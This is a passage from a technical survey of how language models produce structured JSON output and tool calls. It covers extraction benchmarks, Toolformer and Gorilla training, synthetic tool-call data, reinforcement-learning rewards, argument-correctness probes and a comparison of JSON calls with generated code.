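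On Wikipedia, ten models score between 80 and 83 percent, and GPT-5.4 is only 1.4 points ahead of the much older GPT-4.1. Singh and colleagues think such small gains show that progress in reasoning does little for extraction. Another possible explanation is that ambiguous wording and errors in the answer keys limit the achievable score, and that the better models are already close to that limit.

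The Structured Output Benchmark also runs models with reasoning switched off wherever possible, on the grounds that the answer is already in the text. But many of the questions require a model to combine two paragraphs, and developers can leave reasoning on. GPT-5, which always reasons a little, did no better than the others, but it ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so its result is weak evidence about models that reason at length.

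One of the 21 models, Interfaze-Beta, appears to belong to the authors, whose e-mail addresses are at interfaze.ai. It came fifth on Wikipedia and sixth overall, so the test doesn't obviously favor it. But the authors also chose the measures and weights, and the top models' scores are so close that small changes to either could reorder them.

Invalid output explains only a small part of the low scores. About 14 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's meeting answers were invalid, and excluding them would raise its value accuracy from 24 to roughly 28 percent. In a separate run, enforcing the schema through the API raised the model's pass rate on meetings from 86.0 to 95.6 percent and its value accuracy from 23.7 to 27.0 percent.

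GPT-5.4's pass rate unexpectedly fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent under enforcement. The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have cut some objects short.

### E-mails, invoices and financial filings

Other tests also find a gap between valid and correct, with different texts and different scoring. In one of them, enforcing a schema replaced broken output with wrong values. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, asked 22 open-weight models, and GPT-4o for comparison, to extract data from 995 short messages, such as requests for sick leave or IT support. They tried five ways of asking for JSON. These are the totals across models:

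| Method | Entirely correct messages | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing values or fields | Failed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON mode, no schema | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| The same prompt, with JSON mode | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Enforced schema, not in the prompt | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
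| Enforced schema, also in the prompt | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

When the schema was already in the prompt, enforcing it almost eliminated failures, but the number of entirely correct messages fell slightly and the number of wrong values or extra fields rose by 46 percent. Part of the increase comes from messages that used to fail and now produce values, some of which are wrong. A model also can't omit a required field when it hasn't found the value, so it may guess.

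That can't be the whole explanation, because some stronger models also did worse with the enforced schema. GPT-4o got 473 messages at least partly wrong with the prompt alone and 555 with the enforced schema. Most prompt-only failures came from the small Phi-3 models, so a developer with a better model had little to gain from enforcement in this test.

Even GPT-4o and the best open model, Gemma 3 27B, got only about 52 percent of the messages entirely right. GPT-4o had also written the messages from finished JSON records, and Tenckhoff and colleagues then checked them by hand. The task should therefore have been easier than reading real e-mail, where people forget to mention things.

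Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, found a similar gap with GPT-4o mini. An automatic scorer flagged 642 of 1,194 schema-valid answers about invoices and complaints as at least slightly wrong. People have not yet confirmed those flags, and the answers cover only 100 distinct documents, run repeatedly through six Python setups.

The results also show that the software around a model can matter more than the model. GPT-4o mini gave valid answers 100 percent of the time through two of the libraries but only 39 percent of the time through OpenAI's plain toolkit. Each task ran three times, and the plain toolkit's rate was exactly 33.3 percent on three of the five tasks. It reached 100 percent in a small follow-up. The failures therefore look more like a technical fault in two of the three runs than a weakness of the model.

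All of these tests use fairly small schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 PDF documents with schemas of up to 369 fields. No model produced a valid answer for the largest schema, which covers the financial reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

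Each of those reports has about 1,300 values in its key, so even a small error rate per value can make many answers invalid. But if each value had an independent 0.1 percent chance of error, about 27 percent of the answers would still be valid. None were, which implies either a higher error rate or answers that broke off before the end.

| Documents | Fields in schema | Levels of nesting | What happened |
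|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 369 | 4 | No valid output |
| Research papers | 16 | 5 | 39% valid, with lists of over 100 citations |
| Sports results | 12 | 6 | 90% valid |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 3 | Highest share of correct fields |

The credit agreements are 100 to 250 pages long, but their answers need only about 900 tokens, while an answer for a research paper needs more than 20,000. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that models handle long documents and deep nesting better than long answers and broad schemas. They tested only five to ten documents of each kind, so this pattern is plausible but not firmly established. They also used default settings and supplied the schema alongside a prompt, apparently without enforcing it, so the zero doesn't show that constrained decoding would fail.

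The Structured Output Benchmark avoids the "United States" problem by specifying in the schema how to compare each field. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts must fall within a margin, and another model judges whether names match in meaning. List items can match in any order. On one kind of document, 90 percent of the outputs were valid but only 12.5 percent of the fields passed. More forgiving scoring evidently doesn't close the gap between validity and correctness, although the judge model can also make mistakes.

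### Right values in the wrong record

A correct value can still do harm if it ends up in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues isolated this error with a task that needs no reading comprehension. The model gets a flat list of 48 records, each with fields that specify where it belongs, and has to rearrange them into nested JSON, which a short program could do without mistakes.

In the main test, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2 percent of the values but put only 53.4 percent in the right place. It got one of 24 lists entirely right. Larger models did much better. Gemma 4 31B got 23 of the 24 lists right, but only 12 of 24 when the lists had a different nested structure.

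Most of the errors moved whole records. When Zhang and colleagues could trace a misplaced value, the rest of its record had moved with it 98.6 percent of the time. In the shop's data, an error like this would list order 4490 under Dana Ortiz when it belongs to someone else, but the order's item and status would be correct, and each value would look right on its own.

They found two sources of error. If the input is in random order, the model has to gather each group's records while it writes, and it sometimes puts a record in the wrong group because the two groups are similar. The other source is closing brackets in the wrong place. Gemma sometimes closed a container too early, so later records landed outside it, while Ministral 3 8B sometimes left one open and put the next group inside it. Both models still wrote valid JSON, so a mask that only required valid JSON hardly helped.

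A stricter mask that enforced the shape of the whole tree completely corrected Ministral's output. With this mask, Gemma tended to leave out an entire top-level group instead, until the mask also enforced the number of groups.

The repair has two parts. A program sorts the input into the order of the desired output, and the model writes each record under its full path, without nesting the groups. For the shop, with a second customer numbered 311, such output could look like this:

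```
{
  "208/4471": {"status": "packed"},
  "208/4482": {"status": "shipped"},
  "311/4490": {"status": "packed"}
}
```

Before generating new lists, Zhang and colleagues predicted that sorting would fix the misfiled records, that full paths would fix the bracket errors, and that both together would work best. The number of lists that each model got entirely right, out of 24, supports this:

| Model | Neither | Sorted input | Full paths | Both |
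|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0 | 17 | 0 | 24 |

With both changes, the three models also got every list right in a second structure and in 48 tasks with real protein data. Sorting alone was enough for larger models on lists of up to 96 records.

A program that can sort the records by group could also nest them, and developers should probably have it do so. The task is harder when the text doesn't state the groups outright, as in a chain of e-mails where the model has to work out which customer placed which order. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether their repair helps in such cases.

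## Training a model to write API calls: Toolformer and Gorilla

To call a tool, a model has to put correct values in the right fields, as with any structured output, but it also has to decide whether to make a call and which tool to use. Pre-training helps less with these decisions. Models learn what function calls look like from code, but ordinary prose rarely shows when one would be useful, because people do their sums elsewhere and type in only the answer. Two projects from 2023, Toolformer and Gorilla, created the missing examples in different ways.

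### How Toolformer made its own examples

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use five tools: a calculator, a calendar that returns the current date, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering model and a translation model. Paying people to write thousands of examples would have been expensive, and the calls that people find useful may not be the ones that help a model. So they had GPT-J add calls to ordinary web text and kept the calls that made the text easier for GPT-J to predict.

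For each tool, they wrote a prompt with a few examples like this one:

```
From this, we have 4 * 30 minutes = [Calculator(4 * 30)] 120 minutes.
```

A new piece of web text followed the prompt. At each position in the text, the software calculated the probability that GPT-J would write the opening mark of a call. By default, it kept at most five positions where this probability was above 5 percent and had GPT-J write up to five calls at each. For the calculator and the translator, the software searched only a small part of the texts, so it kept up to 20 positions with no minimum probability and had GPT-J write up to ten calls at each. The software then ran every call and recorded the result.

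GPT-J had not been trained on tool calls at this stage, but with a handful of examples in the prompt it could write calls that software could run. It had therefore learned most of the syntax during pre-training, but not when a call is worth making, and many of the calls it proposed were useless.

### Keeping a calculator call

To filter the calls, Schick and colleagues measured how well GPT-J predicted the text that follows each one. For a text x₁, …, xₙ and a call at position i, the loss is:

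```
L(z) = − Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)     summed over j = i, …, n
```

Here p is the probability that GPT-J gives to the actual next token, log is the natural logarithm, and z is extra text placed in front of the whole passage. The weights w are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens after the call, and zero for the rest. The better GPT-J predicts these five tokens, the lower the loss.

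The software calculates this loss with three different versions of z and compares them:

```
L⁺ = L(call with its result)
L⁻ = min( L(nothing), L(call without its result) )

keep the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ
```

The threshold τ is 1.0 by default and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator. L⁻ includes the call without its result because the question alone can make the answer easier to predict. For example, a question about which state Scranton is in makes the name of a state more likely even before the tool returns a result. Because L⁻ is the smaller of the two losses, any improvement from the question alone doesn't count toward the threshold.

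Suppose a web page says "The shop packed 27 orders on Monday and 48 on Tuesday, which makes 75 orders in all." GPT-J proposes `Calculator(27 + 48)` just before 75, and the calculator returns 75. In this table the weights are real but the probabilities, and therefore the losses, are invented:

| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.333 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
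| orders | 0.267 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| in | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| all | 0.133 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| . | 0.067 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Loss** | | 1.58 | 1.27 | 0.35 |

L⁻ is the smaller of 1.58 and 1.27, so L⁻ − L⁺ is 1.27 − 0.35 = 0.92. This is above 0.5, so the call stays. The default threshold of 1.0 would have removed it. When only the first token's probability changes, as here, the result has to make that token about 4.5 times as likely for the call to pass at 0.5, and about 20 times as likely at 1.0. Out of more than a million documents, the threshold of 0.5 left 3,680 examples with calculator calls, and 1.0 would have left 994.

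The filter works reasonably well, but it measures predictability rather than usefulness. On a page that mentioned 85 patients and, in brackets, 23 percent, GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23, and the call scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned a passage about a 1971 rock single that had nothing to do with the page.

Schick and colleagues inserted the surviving calls and their results into the original texts, then fine-tuned GPT-J on the expanded texts by ordinary next-token prediction to produce Toolformer. When Toolformer writes the arrow that comes before a result, the software pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

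### What Toolformer gained

These are some of the scores, in percent. The third column shows the same model when the software prevents it from starting a call.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (maths word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| DATESET (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
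| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

With a calculator, Toolformer did far better at maths than GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, but it stayed well behind GPT-3 on general knowledge. Schick and colleagues blame the simple search engine, which often returned poor matches, and Toolformer's inability to rephrase a failed search. Fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia articles, but the added calls were not the cause, because a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on the same web pages without calls got the same score as Toolformer with calls off.

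Toolformer learned when to call a tool, but in these tests a rule set by the researchers made it call tools more often. The software started a call whenever the opening mark was among the model's ten most likely tokens. With normal decoding, which starts a call only if the mark is the most likely token, the model called a tool on 40.3 percent of the T-REx questions and 8.5 percent of the questions in WebQuestions, another factual test. The researchers' rule produced nearly all of the gain from tool calls on WebQuestions, where the model scored 18.9 percent with calls off, 19.3 percent with normal decoding and 26.3 percent with the rule.

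Toolformer also could not use one tool's output as another tool's input, as a shop assistant must when it lists a customer's orders before cancelling them. Its training data contained no such chains because each call was generated independently, and the test software allowed only one call per question. Adding a sixth tool would mean preparing new data and fine-tuning again, because the model learned about its tools only through training.

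### Gorilla and its documentation

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, dealt with more than 1,600 tools instead of five. Their tools were calls that load a machine-learning model from one of three public collections: Torch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Hugging Face. A correct answer is a line of Python such as this one, which loads an image classifier:

```
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
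```

Patil and colleagues collected the documentation of about 1,650 API calls and turned each page into a JSON object with fields for the purpose, the call, its arguments and example code. For each call, GPT-4 then wrote ten requests that a user might make, with instructions not to name the call. People wrote only 18 examples. Patil and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on one-round conversations in which the user makes a request and the model answers with the call.

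The Gorilla paper also describes a second version of the model, trained with the relevant documentation in the prompt after the words "Use this API documentation for reference". When this version is in use, a search program called a retriever finds the most relevant page and adds it to the request. If the owner of an API changes it, the developer only has to update the page. In one of the paper's examples, the documentation switched from a model called ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, and Gorilla's answer changed accordingly. The paper doesn't measure how often this works.

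Patil and colleagues check an answer by parsing it into a syntax tree, which represents code as a hierarchy with the function at the top and its arguments below, and looking for a match among the trees of all the documented calls. In the line above, the function and the arguments `pytorch/vision` and `densenet121` must match, but the test ignores the last argument because it is optional. Comparing answers as plain text would be too strict, because two lines of Python can differ in spacing or optional arguments and do the same thing. Running the code would not show whether the answer is correct either, since more than 40 different models can classify an image.

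This method also gives a precise definition of an invented call (the usual term is hallucination). A call is invented if it matches nothing in the database. If it matches a real call that doesn't fit the request, it counts as an ordinary error. Here are the shares of correct and invented calls, in percent:

| Model | Page in prompt | Torch Hub: correct | Invented | TensorFlow Hub: correct | Invented |
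|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude | none | 18.8 | 65.6 | 9.2 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 | none | 38.7 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 48.4 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 47.9 |
| Gorilla | none | 59.1 | 7.0 | 83.8 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | the right one | 16.1 | 79.0 | 12.6 | 87.0 |
| Claude | the right one | 63.4 | 3.8 | 74.7 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4 | the right one | 66.1 | 0.5 | 55.9 | 38.0 |
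| GPT-3.5 | the right one | 66.3 | 1.6 | 95.0 | 0.3 |
| Gorilla, second version | the right one | 67.2 | 0 | 94.2 | 1.9 |

Without documentation, the early-2023 versions of GPT-4 and Claude invented most of their TensorFlow calls. They had learned the pattern of a loading call in pre-training and filled in plausible-sounding names. The measured rates of invented calls are probably a little too high, because Patil and colleagues dropped poorly documented models from the database, and a call to one of those models would count as invented.

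Gorilla's lead in this condition is less impressive than it looks, because Patil and colleagues split the data by request, so the same call could appear in both training and testing. With ten requests per call, most of the tested calls had probably appeared in Gorilla's training data. Its score therefore measures how well it memorised a catalogue that the other models were never given.

In the lower half of the table, where the prompt contained the right page, GPT-3.5 did as well as Gorilla with no special training on these calls. LLaMA-7B, which had no post-training to follow instructions, still invented about four calls in five. A model apparently needs some post-training to use documentation, but not on the particular API. Four quite different models all score about two-thirds on Torch Hub and no higher, which suggests a problem with the test questions rather than with the models.

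The wrong page makes Gorilla less accurate. With an older keyword-based retriever, the second version got only 41.9 percent of the TensorFlow calls right, half the share that the first version got right with no page. When Patil and colleagues gave the second version no page, it got no calls right in any of the three collections.

### Definitions in the prompt and special tokens

The tool definitions that OpenAI introduced in June 2023 follow the same principle as Gorilla's second version. The model has learned from many other tools how to use a description in its prompt, so a shop can write a definition of cancel_order and use it the same day without training anything.

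For this to work, the definitions, messages, calls and results must all reach the model in the layout it saw during training. A chat template is the set of rules that turns them into a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI publishes the template for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. The template rewrites every JSON definition as a type declaration in the style of TypeScript, a programming language. The definition of cancel_order becomes roughly this:

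```
type cancel_order = (_: { order_id: number }) => any;
```

Declarations like this are common in code on GitHub, so the template presents a new tool in a notation the model already learned in pre-training. The model ends a tool call with special token 200012 and a finished answer to the user with a different token, so the software can use the last token to decide whether to run a tool or display the text.

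Toolformer marked its calls with ordinary square brackets, which kept GPT-J's vocabulary unchanged, but square brackets also occur in prose and JSON. A special token has its own number in the vocabulary and no other use, and the software can prevent text typed by a user from being encoded as one.

The model learns these tokens in post-training, from conversations that contain calls. Such conversations have no common format. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets that recorded calls, arguments and results in incompatible ways. It converted every conversation to a sequence of query, action, observation and answer, and described all tools in JSON Schema. The resulting dataset had about 387,000 conversations, to which it added 2,937 synthetic ones.

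Each synthetic conversation comes with 20 tool definitions, including the right ones, some that closely resemble them and five chosen at random, so the model has to learn to choose tools as well as write calls. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked exactly the right tools in 93.0 percent of single-turn tests, more than GPT, Gemini and Claude models running with little or no reasoning. This measure compares only tool names, so a call to the right tool with a wrong order number would pass.

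### Synthetic calls that software can check

Other models now write most training conversations that contain tool calls, and the hard part is removing the bad ones. In *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) used the fact that calls can be tested by running them. They started with 16,464 web APIs from an earlier dataset and discarded those that had poor documentation, took no parameters or no longer worked. This left 3,539, and adding 134 Python functions brought the total to 3,673.

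A model received one or more of these APIs with a few examples, and wrote a user's request and the calls to answer it. Each pair then had to pass three checks. The first rejected broken JSON and any function or argument that did not exist. The second ran the calls and rejected those that failed. In the third, another model judged whether the results answered the request. Pairs that passed all three were added to the pool of examples for later prompts.

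Liu and colleagues asked four models for 40,000 pairs each. This table shows how many pairs each check removed:

| Model that wrote the pairs | Format | Running the call | Meaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 38% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 84% |

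Format errors were the least common type of failure for every model. For DeepSeek-Coder, almost four times as many calls failed when run as failed the format check. A dataset checked only for valid JSON would have kept all the calls that failed when run, and a model trained on it would have learned to imitate them.

The released dataset contains about 60,000 pairs from the two best models. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on APIGen data ranked sixth on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calls, ahead of GPT-4o. That result deserves some caution because Liu and colleagues modelled their four kinds of request on the test's categories. Earlier public data had almost no examples of one of these kinds, in which a single request needs several calls at once.

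ToolACE is a similar project that also creates the tools. *HyFunc* (2026) describes it as a pipeline in which "self-evolution" produces new tools, several models act out dialogues involving them, and two layers of checks filter the results. Dialogues can include cases that single pairs of request and call lack, such as when the user forgets to give the order number and the model should ask for it.

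### Simulated tools

Developers can run every call to a weather service to produce training data, but they can't repeatedly cancel the same order. Live services also limit how many requests they accept, and they change from day to day. Developers therefore train models with simulated tools. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports on Kimi K2, Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 and other leading open models all show that synthetic data is central to training them as agents. The companies haven't released this data or described in detail how they made it, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's skill comes from it.

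*K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a different family of open models from Kimi K2, gives more detail. One of its pipelines starts with just the name of a field, such as flight booking, and builds a working environment with tools for it. Software then builds a graph of how the tools depend on each other. In the shop example, a tool that lists orders returns an order number, and cancel_order requires one, so an edge connects them. Each training task is a path through the graph. Every task therefore uses only tools that exist, and the model gets plenty of practice with chained calls, which were missing from Toolformer's training data.

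In a second pipeline, a language model simulates the tools. It reads the documentation, the schema and everything that has happened so far, and checks that the call has all required arguments, no invented ones and the right types. Then it writes a realistic result. A schema validator makes much the same checks. If the model being trained asks for order 4417 instead of 4471, the simulator may well make up a plausible order 4417, and the mistake goes unnoticed.

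The conversations from this second pipeline go into mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. The boundary between learning from text and learning to use tools is becoming less clear in other ways too. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes a method that turns ordinary texts into conversations with tool calls, without starting from a fixed list of tools. Toolformer also started from ordinary text, but it could only insert calls to existing tools.

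### Rewards for finished tasks

A model trained only by imitation has few examples of how to recover from a failed call, because the filters have removed most of the failures. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since 2024 towards reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The task takes place in a simulated environment because practising on real customers would be slow, risky and impossible to repeat exactly.

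A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. The method then calculates how much better or worse the attempt was than the group:

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)
```

μ is the average reward of the group, σ is its standard deviation, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempt i if Aᵢ is positive and lowers it if Aᵢ is negative. Other terms in the full formula limit how much the model can change at once.

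Suppose the task is to cancel all of Dana Ortiz's unshipped orders, and the reward is 1 if the right orders are cancelled at the end and 0 otherwise. The model tries four times and succeeds once. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so the successful attempt gets about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. Nobody has to write down the correct calls, and the model can find a method that no example showed, such as listing the orders a second time to check the result.

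If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The tasks must therefore be neither too easy nor too hard for the model at that point in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes controlling the difficulty of synthetic tasks as a recurring problem. Every token in an attempt also gets the same Aᵢ, so if the successful attempt included a pointless search, training makes that search more likely too. Hu and colleagues list deciding which calls in a long chain deserve credit as an open problem.

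Rewards can also teach a model when not to use a tool. Toolformer's filter did not account for how much computation a call takes. Hu and colleagues report that ReTool, a reinforcement learning method, reduced unnecessary calls by helping models identify when their own knowledge was enough.

### Valid calls with wrong arguments

In a preliminary check of seven leading models, *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) found that only 2.1 percent of failed calls broke the schema. The rest followed the schema but had wrong values. Training data can have the same fault. In an illustration in *UniToolCall*, the request is for a flight to Beijing, but the call gives the destination as NRT, the code for an airport near Tokyo, and the answer then reports a flight to Beijing.

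Yu and colleagues built a test called ParamBench from 81 APIs for managing cloud networks. The model is given the tool to call and only has to fill in the arguments. Some values are several levels deep in nested objects. Others depend on each other. For instance, one field may be required only if another has a certain value, and this rule appears only in the English description. Still others come from an earlier call's result, which can have dozens of similar fields.

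Researchers found that they could often use the list of numbers a model holds just before it writes a value to predict whether that value will be right. They fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that turns this list into a probability that the value is correct. Given one right and one wrong value, the probe scores the right one higher 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 91.4 percent for the model's own token probabilities.

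This makes it possible to filter training data without an answer key. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples with known answers. The model then wrote several calls for each of many unlabelled requests, and they kept the best call if the probe's average score for its arguments passed a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on both sets. Averaged over five open models and seven tests, these are the shares of calls with every argument right:

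| Training | Entirely correct calls |
|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 19.7% |
| Small set with known answers | 51.6% |
| The same, plus all of the model's own calls | 53.9% |
| The same, plus calls that passed the probe | 59.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced four-fifths of the total gain. Much of that came from better formatting, because models without post-training often failed to write a well-formed set of arguments. Using the probe to choose which calls to keep added 5.7 points over keeping every call the model wrote.

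Yu and colleagues also use the probe while the model is running, to choose among several candidate calls or combine their best values. With both methods, Qwen3-8B averaged 62.5 percent across the seven tests, while the best of four other small models built for tool use averaged 40.8. This comparison favours Yu and colleagues' model, which was trained on examples from each test, while the others were given only three examples in the prompt. On ParamBench, where the tested APIs were new to it, the model got 33.1 percent of the calls entirely right, the same as the best of the others.

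On that test it filled in most fields correctly, with a field-level score of 79.8 out of 100, but one wrong field is enough to make a call wrong. The probe is also specific to the dataset, model and sampling settings it was fitted on. A team using one would need its own set of checked calls and would have to fit a new probe whenever it changed the model.

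## JSON calls against code: a 2026 test of 14 models

Post-training usually teaches a model to write each tool call as a separate JSON object. A model could instead write a short program that makes all the calls for a task, which is closer to the code it saw in pre-training. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 14 models. Most of the requests came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the best-known test of tool calls.

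### The Berkeley leaderboard

The group that built Gorilla also runs this leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name. Its basic requests need only one response from the model and fall into four categories, illustrated here with the shop:

| Category | Tools offered | Calls needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one | "Cancel order 4471" |
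| Multiple | several | one | The same request, with tools for cancelling, refunding and tracking |
| Parallel | one | several | "Cancel orders 4471 and 4490" |
| Parallel multiple | several | several | "Cancel order 4471 and track order 4482" |

Other requests fit none of the available tools, and the model passes the test by making no call. The second version of the benchmark added "live" examples from companies and open-source developers, 2,251 of them according to LLM Stats' *BFCL v2*. The scoring program compares syntax trees, as in the Gorilla tests, so it can check a call without running it.

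The third version added conversations in which the user makes several requests and the model has to remember earlier ones. LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* reports 1,000 test cases in areas such as travel booking and file management. The scoring program also checks the state of the simulated system, for instance whether the right file has moved. The fourth and current version adds tests of web search, memory, and sensitivity to format changes, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

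In this version, web search and memory make up 40 percent of the overall score and multi-turn conversations 30 percent. Curated single-turn requests, live requests, and requests that call for no tool count for 10 percent each. The weights come from LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a tracker that also copies results from the official board, last updated on April 12, 2026. The highest overall score it lists is 77.5 percent. These are four of the other models, in percent:

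| Model | Overall | Curated | Live | No tool fits | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 72.4 | 87.6 | 80.9 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 55.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 69.6 | 88.3 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 58.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9 | 81.9 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 28.1 | 75.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 76.4 | 47.9 | 21.5 | 26.7 |

Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, has the best scores of the four on single-turn requests and the worst overall. Single-turn scores are therefore weak evidence of which model makes the better agent. Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models did very well on single-turn requests but still struggled with memory and long tasks.

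### Writing a program instead

Researchers had already used models to write code that controlled robots and game characters. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into CodeAct, a general method for agents. The model writes Python, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output or error message before continuing.

One of Patel and colleagues' examples asks for a circle's circumference, given a radius of 7, and a square's area, given a side of 5. With JSON, the model writes two calls, roughly like this:

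```
{"name": "circumference", "arguments": {"radius": 7}}
{"name": "area_square", "arguments": {"side": 5}}
```

With code, it writes a script along these lines:

```
import json
import stubs

circle = stubs.circumference(radius=7)
square = stubs.area_square(side=5)
print(json.dumps([circle, square]))
```

The two functions come from a file of stubs, which are short stand-in functions. In a working system, each stub passes its arguments to the real tool. The model still has to make one ordinary tool call, which passes the whole script as an argument to a tool that runs code.

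The script saves nothing here, since a model can usually write two independent JSON calls in one response. It helps more when one call depends on the result of another. This script would cancel all of Dana Ortiz's packed orders:

```
for order in list_orders(customer_id=208):
    if order["status"] == "packed":
        cancel_order(order_id=order["order_id"])
```

With JSON calls, the model has to read the list of orders and copy each number into a new call, and it could miscopy one, such as by writing 4417 instead of 4471. The script passes each number from one function to the other as a variable, so the model never has to write it.

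Wang and colleagues tested 17 models. On requests that needed only one call, code was the best format for eight models and JSON for five, all of them closed models that Wang and colleagues suspect had special training in JSON. They then wrote 82 tasks that typically need several calls to several tools. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 74.4 percent of these with code and 52.4 percent with JSON. It also took fewer turns with code, an average of 5.5 instead of 7.6.

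The gain didn't extend to weak models. The best open model solved 13.4 percent of the tasks with code and 15.9 percent with JSON. Wang and colleagues also designed the tasks to need combinations of tools, which is where code has its main advantage.

### Results for 14 models

Patel and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers took 309 requests from the leaderboard's eight single-turn categories, four curated and four live. An answer had to contain every required call with the right arguments, although the scoring program ignored capitalization and punctuation. A script that crashed scored zero. The table also includes a separate test of 52 tasks with chained calls. All figures are in percent.

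| Model | Single-turn: JSON | Single-turn: code | Chains: JSON | Chains: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 |
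| GPT-5 nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 |

On the single-turn requests, ten models did better with code than with JSON calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well with both. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most, 10.6 points each. For Sol, that is about 256 correct answers instead of 223. These are the only two gains for which the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two methods don't overlap.

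The average over all 14 models still slightly favors JSON, by 78.6 to 77.0 percent, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini lost 20 to 27 points with code. In scripts of several lines, these three wrote the two characters `\n` where Python needs a real line break:

```
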